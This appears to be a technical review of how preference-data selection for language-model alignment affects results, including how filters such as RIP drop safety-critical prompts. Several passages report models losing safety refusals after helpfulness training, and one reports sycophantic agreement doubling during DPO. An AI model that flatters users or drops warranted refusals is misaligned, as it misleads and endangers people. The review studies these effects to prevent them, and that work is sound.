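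A study of policy training reached the opposite conclusion about responses. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) added responses from two older models to the pairs in HH-RLHF and ranked the responses with a reward model. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on sets of 48,000 ranked responses each. The model's average reward score rose from 55.2 with 24,000 prompts and two responses per prompt to 55.9 with 16,000 prompts and three responses, and to 57.5 with 12,000 prompts and four.

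These budgets may not be equal when counted in comparisons. Choosing between two responses takes one comparison, but ranking four can take five, so the third plan might need 60,000 comparisons against 24,000 for the first. The result holds even with fewer comparisons, since 3,000 prompts with four responses each take at most 15,000 and still gave a score of 55.4. It is less clear what the extra responses contributed, because the best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, and Song and colleagues saw similar gains when the model simply imitated the top response. Their LLaMA results also come from single runs.

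*Annotation-Efficient Language Model Alignment via Diverse and Representative Response Texts* (2024) covers a wider range. Each plan below has the same total number of judged responses. The figures are percentage win rates against the starting Mistral model, measured with three reward models.

| How the training pair arises | Share of prompts | Judged per prompt | OASST | Eurus | PairRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
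| Two random responses | All | 2 | 59.9 | 57.9 | 56.2 |
| Best and worst of 4 | 1/2 | 4 | 60.3 | 58.2 | 56.6 |
| Best and worst of 8 | 1/4 | 8 | 60.6 | 58.0 | 56.0 |
| Best and worst of 128 | 1/64 | 128 | 51.6 | 52.9 | 50.2 |
| Two varied, representative responses | All | 2 | 62.4 | 60.3 | 57.0 |

The plans with two to eight judged responses per prompt hardly differ, because clearer pairs make up for having fewer prompts. With 128, almost all the benefit of training disappears. The plan in the last row, AEPO, keeps every prompt and chooses two responses from a larger sample before anyone judges them. It beats all the other plans, but it needs tuning. It did worse than random pairs when the weight that balances its two aims was set to zero.

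These results are reasonably consistent. Song and colleagues went from two responses to four, a range in which each added response still makes the pairs clearer. New questions are the main need in the range Hou and colleagues studied, from five solutions to 40. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found a similar pattern in test sets for reward models. With a fixed number of comparisons, more responses per prompt made a test better at predicting how well a reward model picks the best of several answers, but the benefit faded quickly. More responses did not significantly improve predictions of PPO training results.

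*Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) recommends choosing from more candidates when labels are scarce, and from fewer when labels are cheap and generation is the bottleneck. The advice is sensible, but the paper understates how many comparisons human annotators would have to make to follow it. It says that a knockout tournament finds the best of N responses in at most log₂ N comparisons, rounded up, but that is the number of rounds. A tournament with eight responses has three rounds but takes seven comparisons, because every response except the winner has to lose once.

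### Repeating prompts in Tülu 3

The Tülu 3 paper tested whether enlarging a preference dataset by reusing its prompts improves performance. UltraFeedback has four scored responses to each prompt, which can form up to six pairs. When the data was expanded this way from about 64,000 pairs to about 383,000, average performance stayed about the same and a few benchmark scores fell slightly. Adding new prompts instead improved several scores. The paper concluded that collecting unique prompts is more worthwhile.

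Four scores already determine the winner of all six pairs, so the larger dataset contained no new responses or judgements. Training six times as much on the same judgements helped little, but the experiment doesn't rule out that new responses to the same prompts would have helped more.

### Choosing responses while the prompts stay fixed

*ActiveUltraFeedback* labels every prompt and picks two of 30 responses to each, which isolates the effect of response selection. Melikidze and colleagues propose two selection rules that use predicted scores and their uncertainty to look for a wide difference in quality. DRTS draws one set of plausible scores and takes the response with the highest, then draws another set and takes the response with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the pair whose difference could be largest, given the uncertainty.

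The table shows the improvement, in points, over the starting 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The first column is the average across four benchmarks after DPO, and the second is for a separately trained reward model on RewardBench 2. Melikidze and colleagues estimate that differences below 0.8 points in the first column and 2 points in the second could be noise.

| How the pair is chosen | After DPO | Reward model |
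|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain comparison | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Best and worst of 30, all judged | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| Large Qwen model's response over a small one's | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| DRTS | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| DeltaUCB | 12.0 | 33.9 |

With either of the new rules, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced a better policy than 60,000 labels on random pairs. The pipeline collects one label per prompt, so the smaller sets had at most a sixth as many prompts. Choosing better pairs therefore clearly helped more than adding prompts in this comparison. More than half of DRTS's lead over random pairs comes from AlpacaEval 2, but DRTS also led on the other three benchmarks.

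The reduction in labels is much smaller for reward models, which needed about 40,000 to match training on a full dataset of ordinary pairs. Random pairs already worked well for reward models, and Melikidze and colleagues infer that variety matters more for them than a wide difference in quality.

The Qwen pairing was the best rule in the table for DPO, and it needs no labels. A developer who only wants to run DPO on common kinds of prompt may therefore not need a labelling budget. But the rule failed for reward models and did much worse with two alternatives to DPO.

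### When prompts matter more

Choosing prompts carefully can help when everything else stays the same. *ALMA* (2024) compared 50,000 random prompts with 50,000 spread across clusters, and the spread-out set did better on every alignment benchmark. But whether better prompts, more prompts or better responses matter most depends on the pipeline.

The case for prompts is strongest for reward models, at least when it comes to the number of different prompts. Some evidence also supports it when a policy trains on its own best and worst responses to raw user messages, because RIP's filter improved AlpacaEval scores and a new pairing rule did not. Such data often contains nonsense prompts and useless rejected responses.

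The choice of responses matters more when a developer can draw on many models of different ability, because the possible pairs then vary widely and a random pair is often a poor one. Results from Melikidze and colleagues suggest this, as do those from He and colleagues, who gained more than twice as much from better response pairs as from better prompts.

In reinforcement learning, the policy writes every response and nobody picks pairs. This leaves prompts as the main thing to choose, so they matter more.

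### What each method needs before the first label

Whether prompt selection saves money depends on how much the selection itself costs. Some selection rules use only the prompt, but most also need responses and a model to score them. For example, *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) describes a method that samples eight responses to each prompt and ranks them by the policy's implicit reward, so it doesn't need a separate reward model. The table lists the requirements as they were in the experiments.

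| Method | Responses per prompt | Also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Topic quotas, clusters, intent tags | None | A model to classify or embed prompts |
| BAL-PM | 2 | Several reward models trained on earlier labels |
| D-optimal design | 10 | A reward model, retrained each round |
| Predictive entropy | 8 | The policy's probabilities |
| Implicit rewards | 8 | The policy and its reference model |
| PVar | 5 | A reward model |
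| Score variance across models | 5 | Several models and a judge |
| RIP | 8 to 64, or 2 with existing human ratings | A reward model, unless ratings exist |
| Selective DPO | 2 | Labels on every pair |

Selective DPO therefore can't reduce the number of labels needed. RIP and PVar can, but only if the labels come afterwards from a source other than the reward model, such as a human annotator.

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has 20,000 prompts and that generating and scoring one response costs $0.001. *Balancing the Budget* reports that a comparison label cost $0.67 from a human and $0.0011 from GPT-4o in early 2025.

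| | 5 responses per prompt | 64 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to generate and score | 100,000 | 1,280,000 |
| Cost | $100 | $1,280 |
| Human labels that cost the same | 149 | 1,910 |
| Model labels that cost the same | 90,909 | 1,163,636 |

Selection pays for itself with human labels if it saves a few hundred or a couple of thousand of them, but it can't with model labels, because labelling every prompt once would cost only $22. Melikidze and colleagues likewise claim lower costs only where feedback is the main bottleneck.

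Sampling fewer responses per prompt can keep much of the benefit. RIP raised the validation score by 0.0039 with eight responses per prompt and by 0.0067 with 64, so it achieved nearly 60% of the gain with an eighth of the computation.

The scores also have to be accurate enough to guide the spending. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) works out when cheap ratings can replace expensive ones in evaluating a model. If the errors in the cheap ratings are large compared with the variation in the expensive ones, it is best to buy the expensive rating for every item. The analysis concerns evaluation, but a reward model whose scores are inaccurate on unfamiliar prompts could similarly waste a labelling budget.

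### Why labelled datasets only simulate a saving

Many tests of prompt selection start with a dataset that already has labels, so they don't save any labelling. The researchers choose a tenth of the prompts, train on the labels for those prompts, and compare the result with training on everything. Guo and colleagues tested PVar this way.

Such a retrospective test can make a method look better than it would be in practice, for several reasons. The dataset's creators may already have removed the spam and broken prompts that a real pool contains. Researchers can try several cut-offs and report the one that trained the best model, but a developer would have to buy labels for each attempt. The stored labels also come from annotators who saw an ordinary mixture of prompts. If a method picks mostly hard prompts, annotators will take longer over each one and probably make more mistakes.

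A retrospective test can also underestimate a method, because the stored responses usually come from other models. A rule that targets the policy's own failures therefore never gets labels on the responses it would have selected.

In a prospective trial, the labels are collected after the pairs are selected. Oh and colleagues came close to one when they compared active with random selection in DPO. The policy wrote new responses, each rule selected its pairs, and a judge then labelled them, with three repetitions of each run. Active selection did not reduce the labelling needed. In the harmlessness tests with GPT-5-mini as the judge, random selection gave higher win rates than active selection for all three models, including 85.1% against 66.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. However, the labels came from models, so the trial can't show how either rule works with human annotators.

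*ActiveUltraFeedback* also requests its labels after choosing the pairs. But Melikidze and colleagues tuned the settings of each selection rule, and the figure of 5,000 to 10,000 doesn't include the labels used for tuning.

A convincing trial would fix the selection rule and its cut-offs in advance, then draw one group of prompts by the rule and another at random from the same cleaned, unlabelled pool. Annotators would see the two groups mixed together, without knowing which prompts came from which. The researchers would train models at several labelling budgets to see whether the rule reaches the same score with fewer labels. They would repeat the selection as well as the training, count the cost of generating and scoring responses, and have people or an independent judge evaluate the results.

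The human labels for such a trial need not be expensive. If the budgets were 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000 labels, with each smaller set contained in the next, one repetition would need at most 20,000 labels, or $13,400 at $0.67 each.

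## Easy, rare and safety-critical prompts that selection leaves out

Most selection rules rank prompts by how much the policy could still learn from them. A prompt can also be useful because it keeps the policy doing something it already does well, but rankings by uncertainty, spread or difficulty don't measure that. If the policy gets worse at refusing harmful requests because such prompts were left out, AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the usual tests in these experiments, may not reveal it, because neither tests for refusals.

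### How each group drops out

Guo and colleagues give "Are you an AI assistant?" as an example of a prompt with low PVar, because nearly every response is a version of yes. Selecting for high PVar removes such easy prompts. Training on the remaining prompts still changes the parameters that produce the answer, so the answer can change too, and little in the training prevents this. DPO compares the policy with the reference model only on the responses in its training pairs, and in reinforcement learning the drift penalty covers only the prompts used in training.

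A prompt without spread can therefore still affect training. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such an effect in reinforcement learning that makes several passes over the same responses. A group in which every response fails contributes nothing on the first pass. On later passes, after other groups have changed the policy, the failed group pulls it back towards its earlier behaviour. On a prompt that the policy answers well, the same pull would preserve good behaviour.

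The loss of rare prompts is harder to notice because they add little to any average. If 100 of 100,000 prompts are in Welsh and the policy starts failing all of them, its overall failure rate rises by only 0.1 percentage points. Benchmark averages can hide losses in the same way. In *Tulu 3*, removing the safety data from supervised tuning cut the model's safety score from 93.1 to 74.7 but lowered the average of the other eleven scores by only 0.6 points. Welsh prompts may also have a narrow spread because the policy answers all of them badly, in which case PVar discards them along with the easy ones.

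Selection can drop safety-critical prompts for having either too little spread or too much. If the policy always refuses to explain how to build a bomb, the spread is close to zero and PVar drops the prompt. If it usually refuses but sometimes complies, the spread may be wide enough for RIP to drop it.

Suppose a pool of 100,000 prompts contains 1,000 safety-critical ones, and the policy already handles 950 of these consistently. The developer keeps the 10% of prompts with the widest spread.

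| Prompts kept | Total | Safety-critical | Of these, consistently handled | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 100,000 | 1,000 | 950 | 1% |
| Random tenth | 10,000 | about 100 | about 95 | about 1% |
| Widest tenth by spread | 10,000 | at most 50 | 0 | at most 0.5% |

The bottom row is for the case where all 950 fall below the cut-off, which is likely if their spread is near zero. The policy most needs correcting on the other 50, so keeping them makes sense. But training on 9,950 other prompts could make the policy worse at handling the 950. A developer who selects only once would miss this damage. Measuring spread again in a later round would catch some of it, because a prompt regains its spread once the policy starts to vary on it.

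### What RIP does to unsafe prompts

Yu and colleagues measured this kind of loss most clearly. They had GPT-4 and a large Llama model answer each of their 20,000 WildChat prompts three times, and counted a prompt as unsafe if any response was a refusal on safety grounds.

| Filter | Unsafe share of the remaining prompts |
|---|---|
| None | 12.27% |
| Narrow reward gap | 8.07% |
| High score of rejected response | 0.04% |
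| Long rejected response | 0.02% |
| All three (RIP) | 0.00% |

Refusals are short and score low, so they fail both filters on the rejected response. That response is the lowest-scoring of 64, so a single refusal is enough to remove the prompt if it scores lowest. If the policy refuses 5% of the time, there is a 96% chance that at least one of the 64 responses is a refusal. The count of unsafe prompts probably includes some harmless ones that a cautious model declined, but losing those matters too, because a policy can learn from them when not to refuse.

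Yu and colleagues suggest that, in the best case, filtering could make the model safer. It is at least as plausible that filtering could make the model less safe, because the filtered set contains almost no prompts that the model should refuse. The researchers ran no safety evaluation and left the question to future work.

The correct reading depends partly on the labels the discarded prompts would have had. Yu and colleagues' reward had no explicit safety constraint. If the chosen response to an unsafe prompt complied and the rejected one refused, DPO on the full set would have trained the policy to comply. Dropping that pair would be an improvement, though labelling it correctly would be better.

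*Follow the Gradient* (2026) offers some evidence that filtering can make a model safer. It traced losses of safety to individual training examples and removed those examples. For a small Qwen model, this lowered the score on one attack test from 47.7 to 37.0 (lower is safer), while removing examples at random raised it to 52.0. But that filter targets examples that damage safety, whereas RIP removes nearly every prompt that might provoke a refusal, including those with good labels.

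Selecting for wide spread could have had the opposite effect on the same pool. If the gap filter cut at the median, about 16.5% of the wide-gap prompts it removed were unsafe, compared with 8.07% of the prompts it kept. This fits Guo and colleagues' hacking example, although that request would have a PVar near zero under a policy that always refused.

The scorer also matters. *Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) scores responses for risk and keeps only pairs in which the risk gap is wide and the chosen response is safe enough. For safety training, this reverses RIP's gap rule.

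### Whether policies forget what they have mastered

The evidence on easy prompts comes mostly from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In *MCPO*, Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and called a problem mastered if all 16 attempts at it were correct. Late in training, about a quarter of the problems in a batch were mastered. After one more update, accuracy on problems mastered in the previous step was about 95%.

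In *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found something similar with a Qwen model that reasons about images. They revisited mastered problems 1,275 times during training, and in 269 cases (21%) the new attempts included both right and wrong answers.

Both figures overstate forgetting, because a policy can pass the test for mastery by luck. A policy that solves a problem 95% of the time gets 16 out of 16 right in 44% of trials, and it will average 95% on later attempts even if it hasn't changed. Qin and colleagues normally used eight attempts, and a policy with a constant success rate of 97% would make at least one mistake in 22% of sets of eight, which is about what they observed.

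The controlled comparisons are more convincing because luck affects both sides equally. In one, the policy started from the same checkpoint each time and returned to the same mastered problems either immediately or after a delay of 5 to 40 steps. It retained fewer of them when the delay was longer. In another, the policy solved about 500 validation problems at some point in training, whether or not it had regular review. It later got about 190 of them wrong without review and about 155 wrong with it. Forgetting therefore seems to be real, though smaller than the headline figures suggest.

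Neither experiment used preference labels. Qin and colleagues' training set contained only problems that another model had failed in all four attempts, so it left out easy ones, but their reviews covered only problems in that set. No one has tested whether a policy trained with DPO on high-spread prompts forgets the easy ones.

### Refusals after training on helpfulness alone

Training on preference data that doesn't reward safety can weaken a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) used supervised tuning to teach a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to refuse such requests, then ran DPO on 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. For the version whose earlier training had ended with ordinary web text, the refusal rate fell by an average of 32.2 points across three tests. The drop ranged from 11.7 points on blatantly harmful requests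 to 51.9 on a test whose unsafe prompts resemble safe ones.

Refusals can fall even without training on preference data. When Lu and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to teach the model to find the greatest common divisor of two numbers, refusals fell by 16.9 points. Finding divisors has no obvious connection with harmful requests, so shared parameters are the likely cause. The model was small and had been trained on only about 49 billion words and word fragments before the experiment, so larger models trained on more text may be more stable.

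In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026), DPO on helpfulness alone lowered the share of harmless responses from 46.7% to 38.5%. DPO on harmlessness alone raised it to 90.4%, but further training on helpfulness lowered it to 56.5%. Training on helpfulness first and harmlessness second gave 75.1%, so the last stage has a strong influence.

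Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) reported milder results in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmlessness and then on helpfulness, and measured the share of fixed response pairs for which training had strengthened the model's preference for the harmless response. A score of 50% means no change. On HH-RLHF, the score fell from 67.0% to 61.4% in the second stage. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset with a much stronger safety signal, it went from 95.6% to 95.9%. The gradients for the two aims were nearly at right angles, which suggests that the loss on HH-RLHF came from indirect drift rather than direct conflict between the aims. Scoring fixed pairs may miss some of the damage, because a model can favor the safe response in a pair but still write unsafe responses itself.

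The strongest counter-evidence comes from agents. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four models to use simulated tools safely, for example by checking before deleting a user's files. After further DPO on helpfulness, the models kept 84% of their safety gain, measured relative to models trained only on helpfulness. Plaut expected the opposite and warns that the result doesn't contradict earlier work on chat. Most of the tasks were legitimate requests, so safety meant carrying them out carefully, which can also be helpful.

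Sycophancy, like refusal, can shift without anyone aiming at it. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement with users more than doubled in its DPO stage. The rate was higher after training only on pairs from a large and a small model than after training only on pairs that a GPT model had judged. How developers build pairs can therefore matter as much as which prompts they choose.

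All of these experiments concern data chosen for its subject or purpose. No published experiment seems to have compared refusal rates between a policy trained on high-spread prompts and one trained on random prompts.

### Minority languages and topics

There is even less evidence on languages. Yu and colleagues removed all non-English prompts before they applied RIP, so we can't tell from their results whether it would have kept Spanish or Swahili ones. The single cut-off that can remove a whole topic could also remove a whole language if the reward model gives low scores to responses in that language, but how often this happens is unknown.

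The closest case of selection leaving out a topic is Selective DPO, which discarded many mathematical pairs and left two models worse at mathematics. Gao and colleagues noticed this only because they tested mathematics, so a similar loss could go unnoticed in a topic without a benchmark.

### Whether a few safety examples are enough

The shrinking share in the worked example might not matter if a model needs only a few safety examples. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), citing earlier work, reports that supervised data with about 5% refusals is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

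Pham, Thalanki and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting*, used far fewer. They tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus a varying number of safety examples. They then had a model score the harm in the tuned model's responses from 0 (none) to 4 (severe).

| Safety examples added | Random choice | Equal number per type of harm | Equal number, refusals only |
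|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.37 | 2.37 | 2.37 |
| 50 | 2.16 | 2.13 | 2.07 |
| 100 | 1.84 | 1.82 | 1.59 |
| 150 | 1.48 | 1.32 | 1.19 |
| 250 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The objection is partly right. Adding 250 safety examples, just over 1% of the data, removed most of the harm, and the next 750 removed much less. Too many safety examples also made the model refuse to answer harmless questions, so a developer shouldn't keep every safety prompt.

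But adding safety examples lowers the harm score most steeply in the range where selection would cut them. In the worked example, selecting by spread reduces the safety share from 1% to at most 0.5%. In Pham and colleagues' experiment, a 0.5% share corresponds to about 100 examples, which gave a harm score of 1.84 when chosen at random. A 1% share corresponds to about 200, for which the score would lie between 1.48 and 0.95. RIP cuts further and leaves almost no safety examples.

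These figures may not apply to preference training, where the model learns only from the difference between two responses and the scorer might rank the wrong one higher.

### Quotas and a random share

A quota fixes how many prompts each group gets. With a budget of n prompts and a target share sₖ for group k, the developer takes

nₖ = sₖ · n

prompts from each group and applies the selection rule only within groups. A developer can set the shares by traffic or by harm, as with topic coverage. *Tulu 3* used something close to quotas by cutting down its largest sources. Of the roughly 425,000 prompts it set aside for preference training, 15% concerned safety or requests that a model should decline for other reasons, and 7.6% came from a multilingual dataset.

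In the worked example, a 1% quota reserves 100 of the 10,000 places for safety prompts. Ranking the safety prompts by spread would fill 50 of those places with the prompts the policy handles inconsistently and the other 50 from the 950 it handles well. If the quota were 50 or less, ranking could still exclude every prompt the policy handles well, so it's safer to fill part of each quota at random.

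In the table of harm scores, a finer quota that took an equal number of the 150 examples from each type of harm lowered the score from 1.48 to 1.32, which is not much more than the uncertainty in the figures. The number of safety examples made far more difference than how they were distributed across types of harm. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026), which tests models that control robots, found a safety score of 90.8% when DPO pairs were balanced across tasks and 87.5% when they weren't. Training with balanced pairs also lasted twice as long, so the paper doesn't attribute the difference to balance alone.

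The choice of safety prompts can also affect how often a model needlessly refuses requests. In *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025), DPO on prompts near the boundary between answering and refusing reduced needless refusals more than DPO on random prompts from the same pool. *Tulu 3* also found that adding harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones helped prevent needless refusals.

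Quotas protect only the groups that someone has thought to name. Reserving part of the budget for randomly chosen prompts gives every prompt a chance of selection. Suppose the developer picks 8,000 prompts by spread and 2,000 at random from the other 92,000. Each of those 92,000 then has a 2.2% chance of selection, so about 21 of the 950 settled safety prompts are selected. The random prompts are also a fair sample for checking whether the policy is getting worse at anything.

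The random share protects very small groups only weakly. If the pool has only 20 Welsh prompts and none has a wide spread, the random share has a 64% chance of missing all of them.

### Replay of mastered prompts

Replay returns to prompts that the policy has already mastered. Qin and colleagues' method, ReMind, keeps a queue of them. If all the policy's attempts at a new prompt are correct, the prompt has a one in four chance of joining the queue. Every fifth training step, prompts from the front of the queue fill up to a tenth of the batch, and the policy attempts them again. A prompt leaves the queue if all the new attempts are correct, and otherwise goes to the back.

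Reviews take up about 2% of the training prompts and replace new prompts, so the number of responses per step doesn't change. The scores below are averages over eight tests of reasoning about images.

| Prompts reviewed | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 60.25 |
| Random mastered problems | 62.40 |
| Random problems seen earlier | 62.92 |
| ReMind's queue | 64.06 |

Three further runs of ReMind averaged 64.18, but Qin and colleagues report only one result for GRPO without review. Reviewing earlier problems at random produced 70% of the gain, so simple replay may be good enough. More review didn't help. The score was 63.19 with 4% of the prompts and 62.83 with 10%, possibly because the reviews displaced new problems.

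Liao and colleagues protect mastered problems with a penalty instead. It applies only if the policy's responses to those problems change by more than a set margin in one update:

penalty ∝ max(0, D − δ)

where D is the divergence between the policy before and after the update and δ is the margin. Small changes cost nothing. In Qin and colleagues' comparison, this method (which also gives more weight to problems that the policy usually solves) scored 61.30, above GRPO but below every form of review.

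Replay in preference training can reuse pairs that already have labels. DPO also adjusts how strongly each replayed pair corrects the policy. If the policy's implicit reward for refusing a harmful request is 3 higher than for complying, the pair has a weight of 0.05 and barely affects training. If training on other prompts reduces that lead to 1, the weight rises to 0.27. This adjustment works only while the reference model stays the same. Replay can't protect a prompt that was never labeled.

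### Weighting by the inverse chance of selection

The last remedy corrects for selection in the loss. If prompt i has a probability pᵢ of selection, dividing its loss ℓᵢ by pᵢ compensates for all the similar prompts that weren't chosen:

estimated average loss = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ/pᵢ

The sum runs over the chosen prompts, and N is the size of the full pool. Prompt i enters the sum with probability pᵢ and then counts as ℓᵢ/pᵢ, so on average it contributes ℓᵢ. The expected result is therefore the average loss over the full pool, even when some prompts are more likely to be chosen than others.

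Reweighting requires every prompt to have some chance of selection. Keeping only the tenth of prompts with the widest spread gives the rest a probability of zero, and no weight can make up for their absence. A developer would have to draw prompts at random, with a higher probability for those with wider spread, or add some prompts chosen purely at random.

The correction also makes training noisier. If the selections are independent, the variance of the estimate is

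(1/N²) · Σ ℓᵢ²(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ

with the sum now over the whole pool. Take the 950 settled safety prompts and suppose that each has a loss of 1, so that their true total is 950. If each has a 10% chance of selection, about 95 get in with a weight of 10, and the estimated total has a standard deviation of 92. If a preference for wide spread cuts their chance to 1%, only nine or ten get in, each with a weight of 100. The standard deviation is then 307, almost a third of the total, and the variance is 11 times as large. One mislabelled refusal would do as much damage as 100 wrong labels on prompts that were certain to be chosen.

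Developers can cap the weights to limit this, but a cap brings back some of the original bias. With a maximum weight of 20, the settled safety prompts would count for 190 on average instead of 950. Even without a cap, the method only restores their share of the pool. If safety errors do more harm than others, the developer has to multiply the weights again, which adds more noise. If the developer can identify a group in advance, a quota is simpler because it can guarantee 95 settled prompts with moderate weights instead of nine or ten with very large ones.
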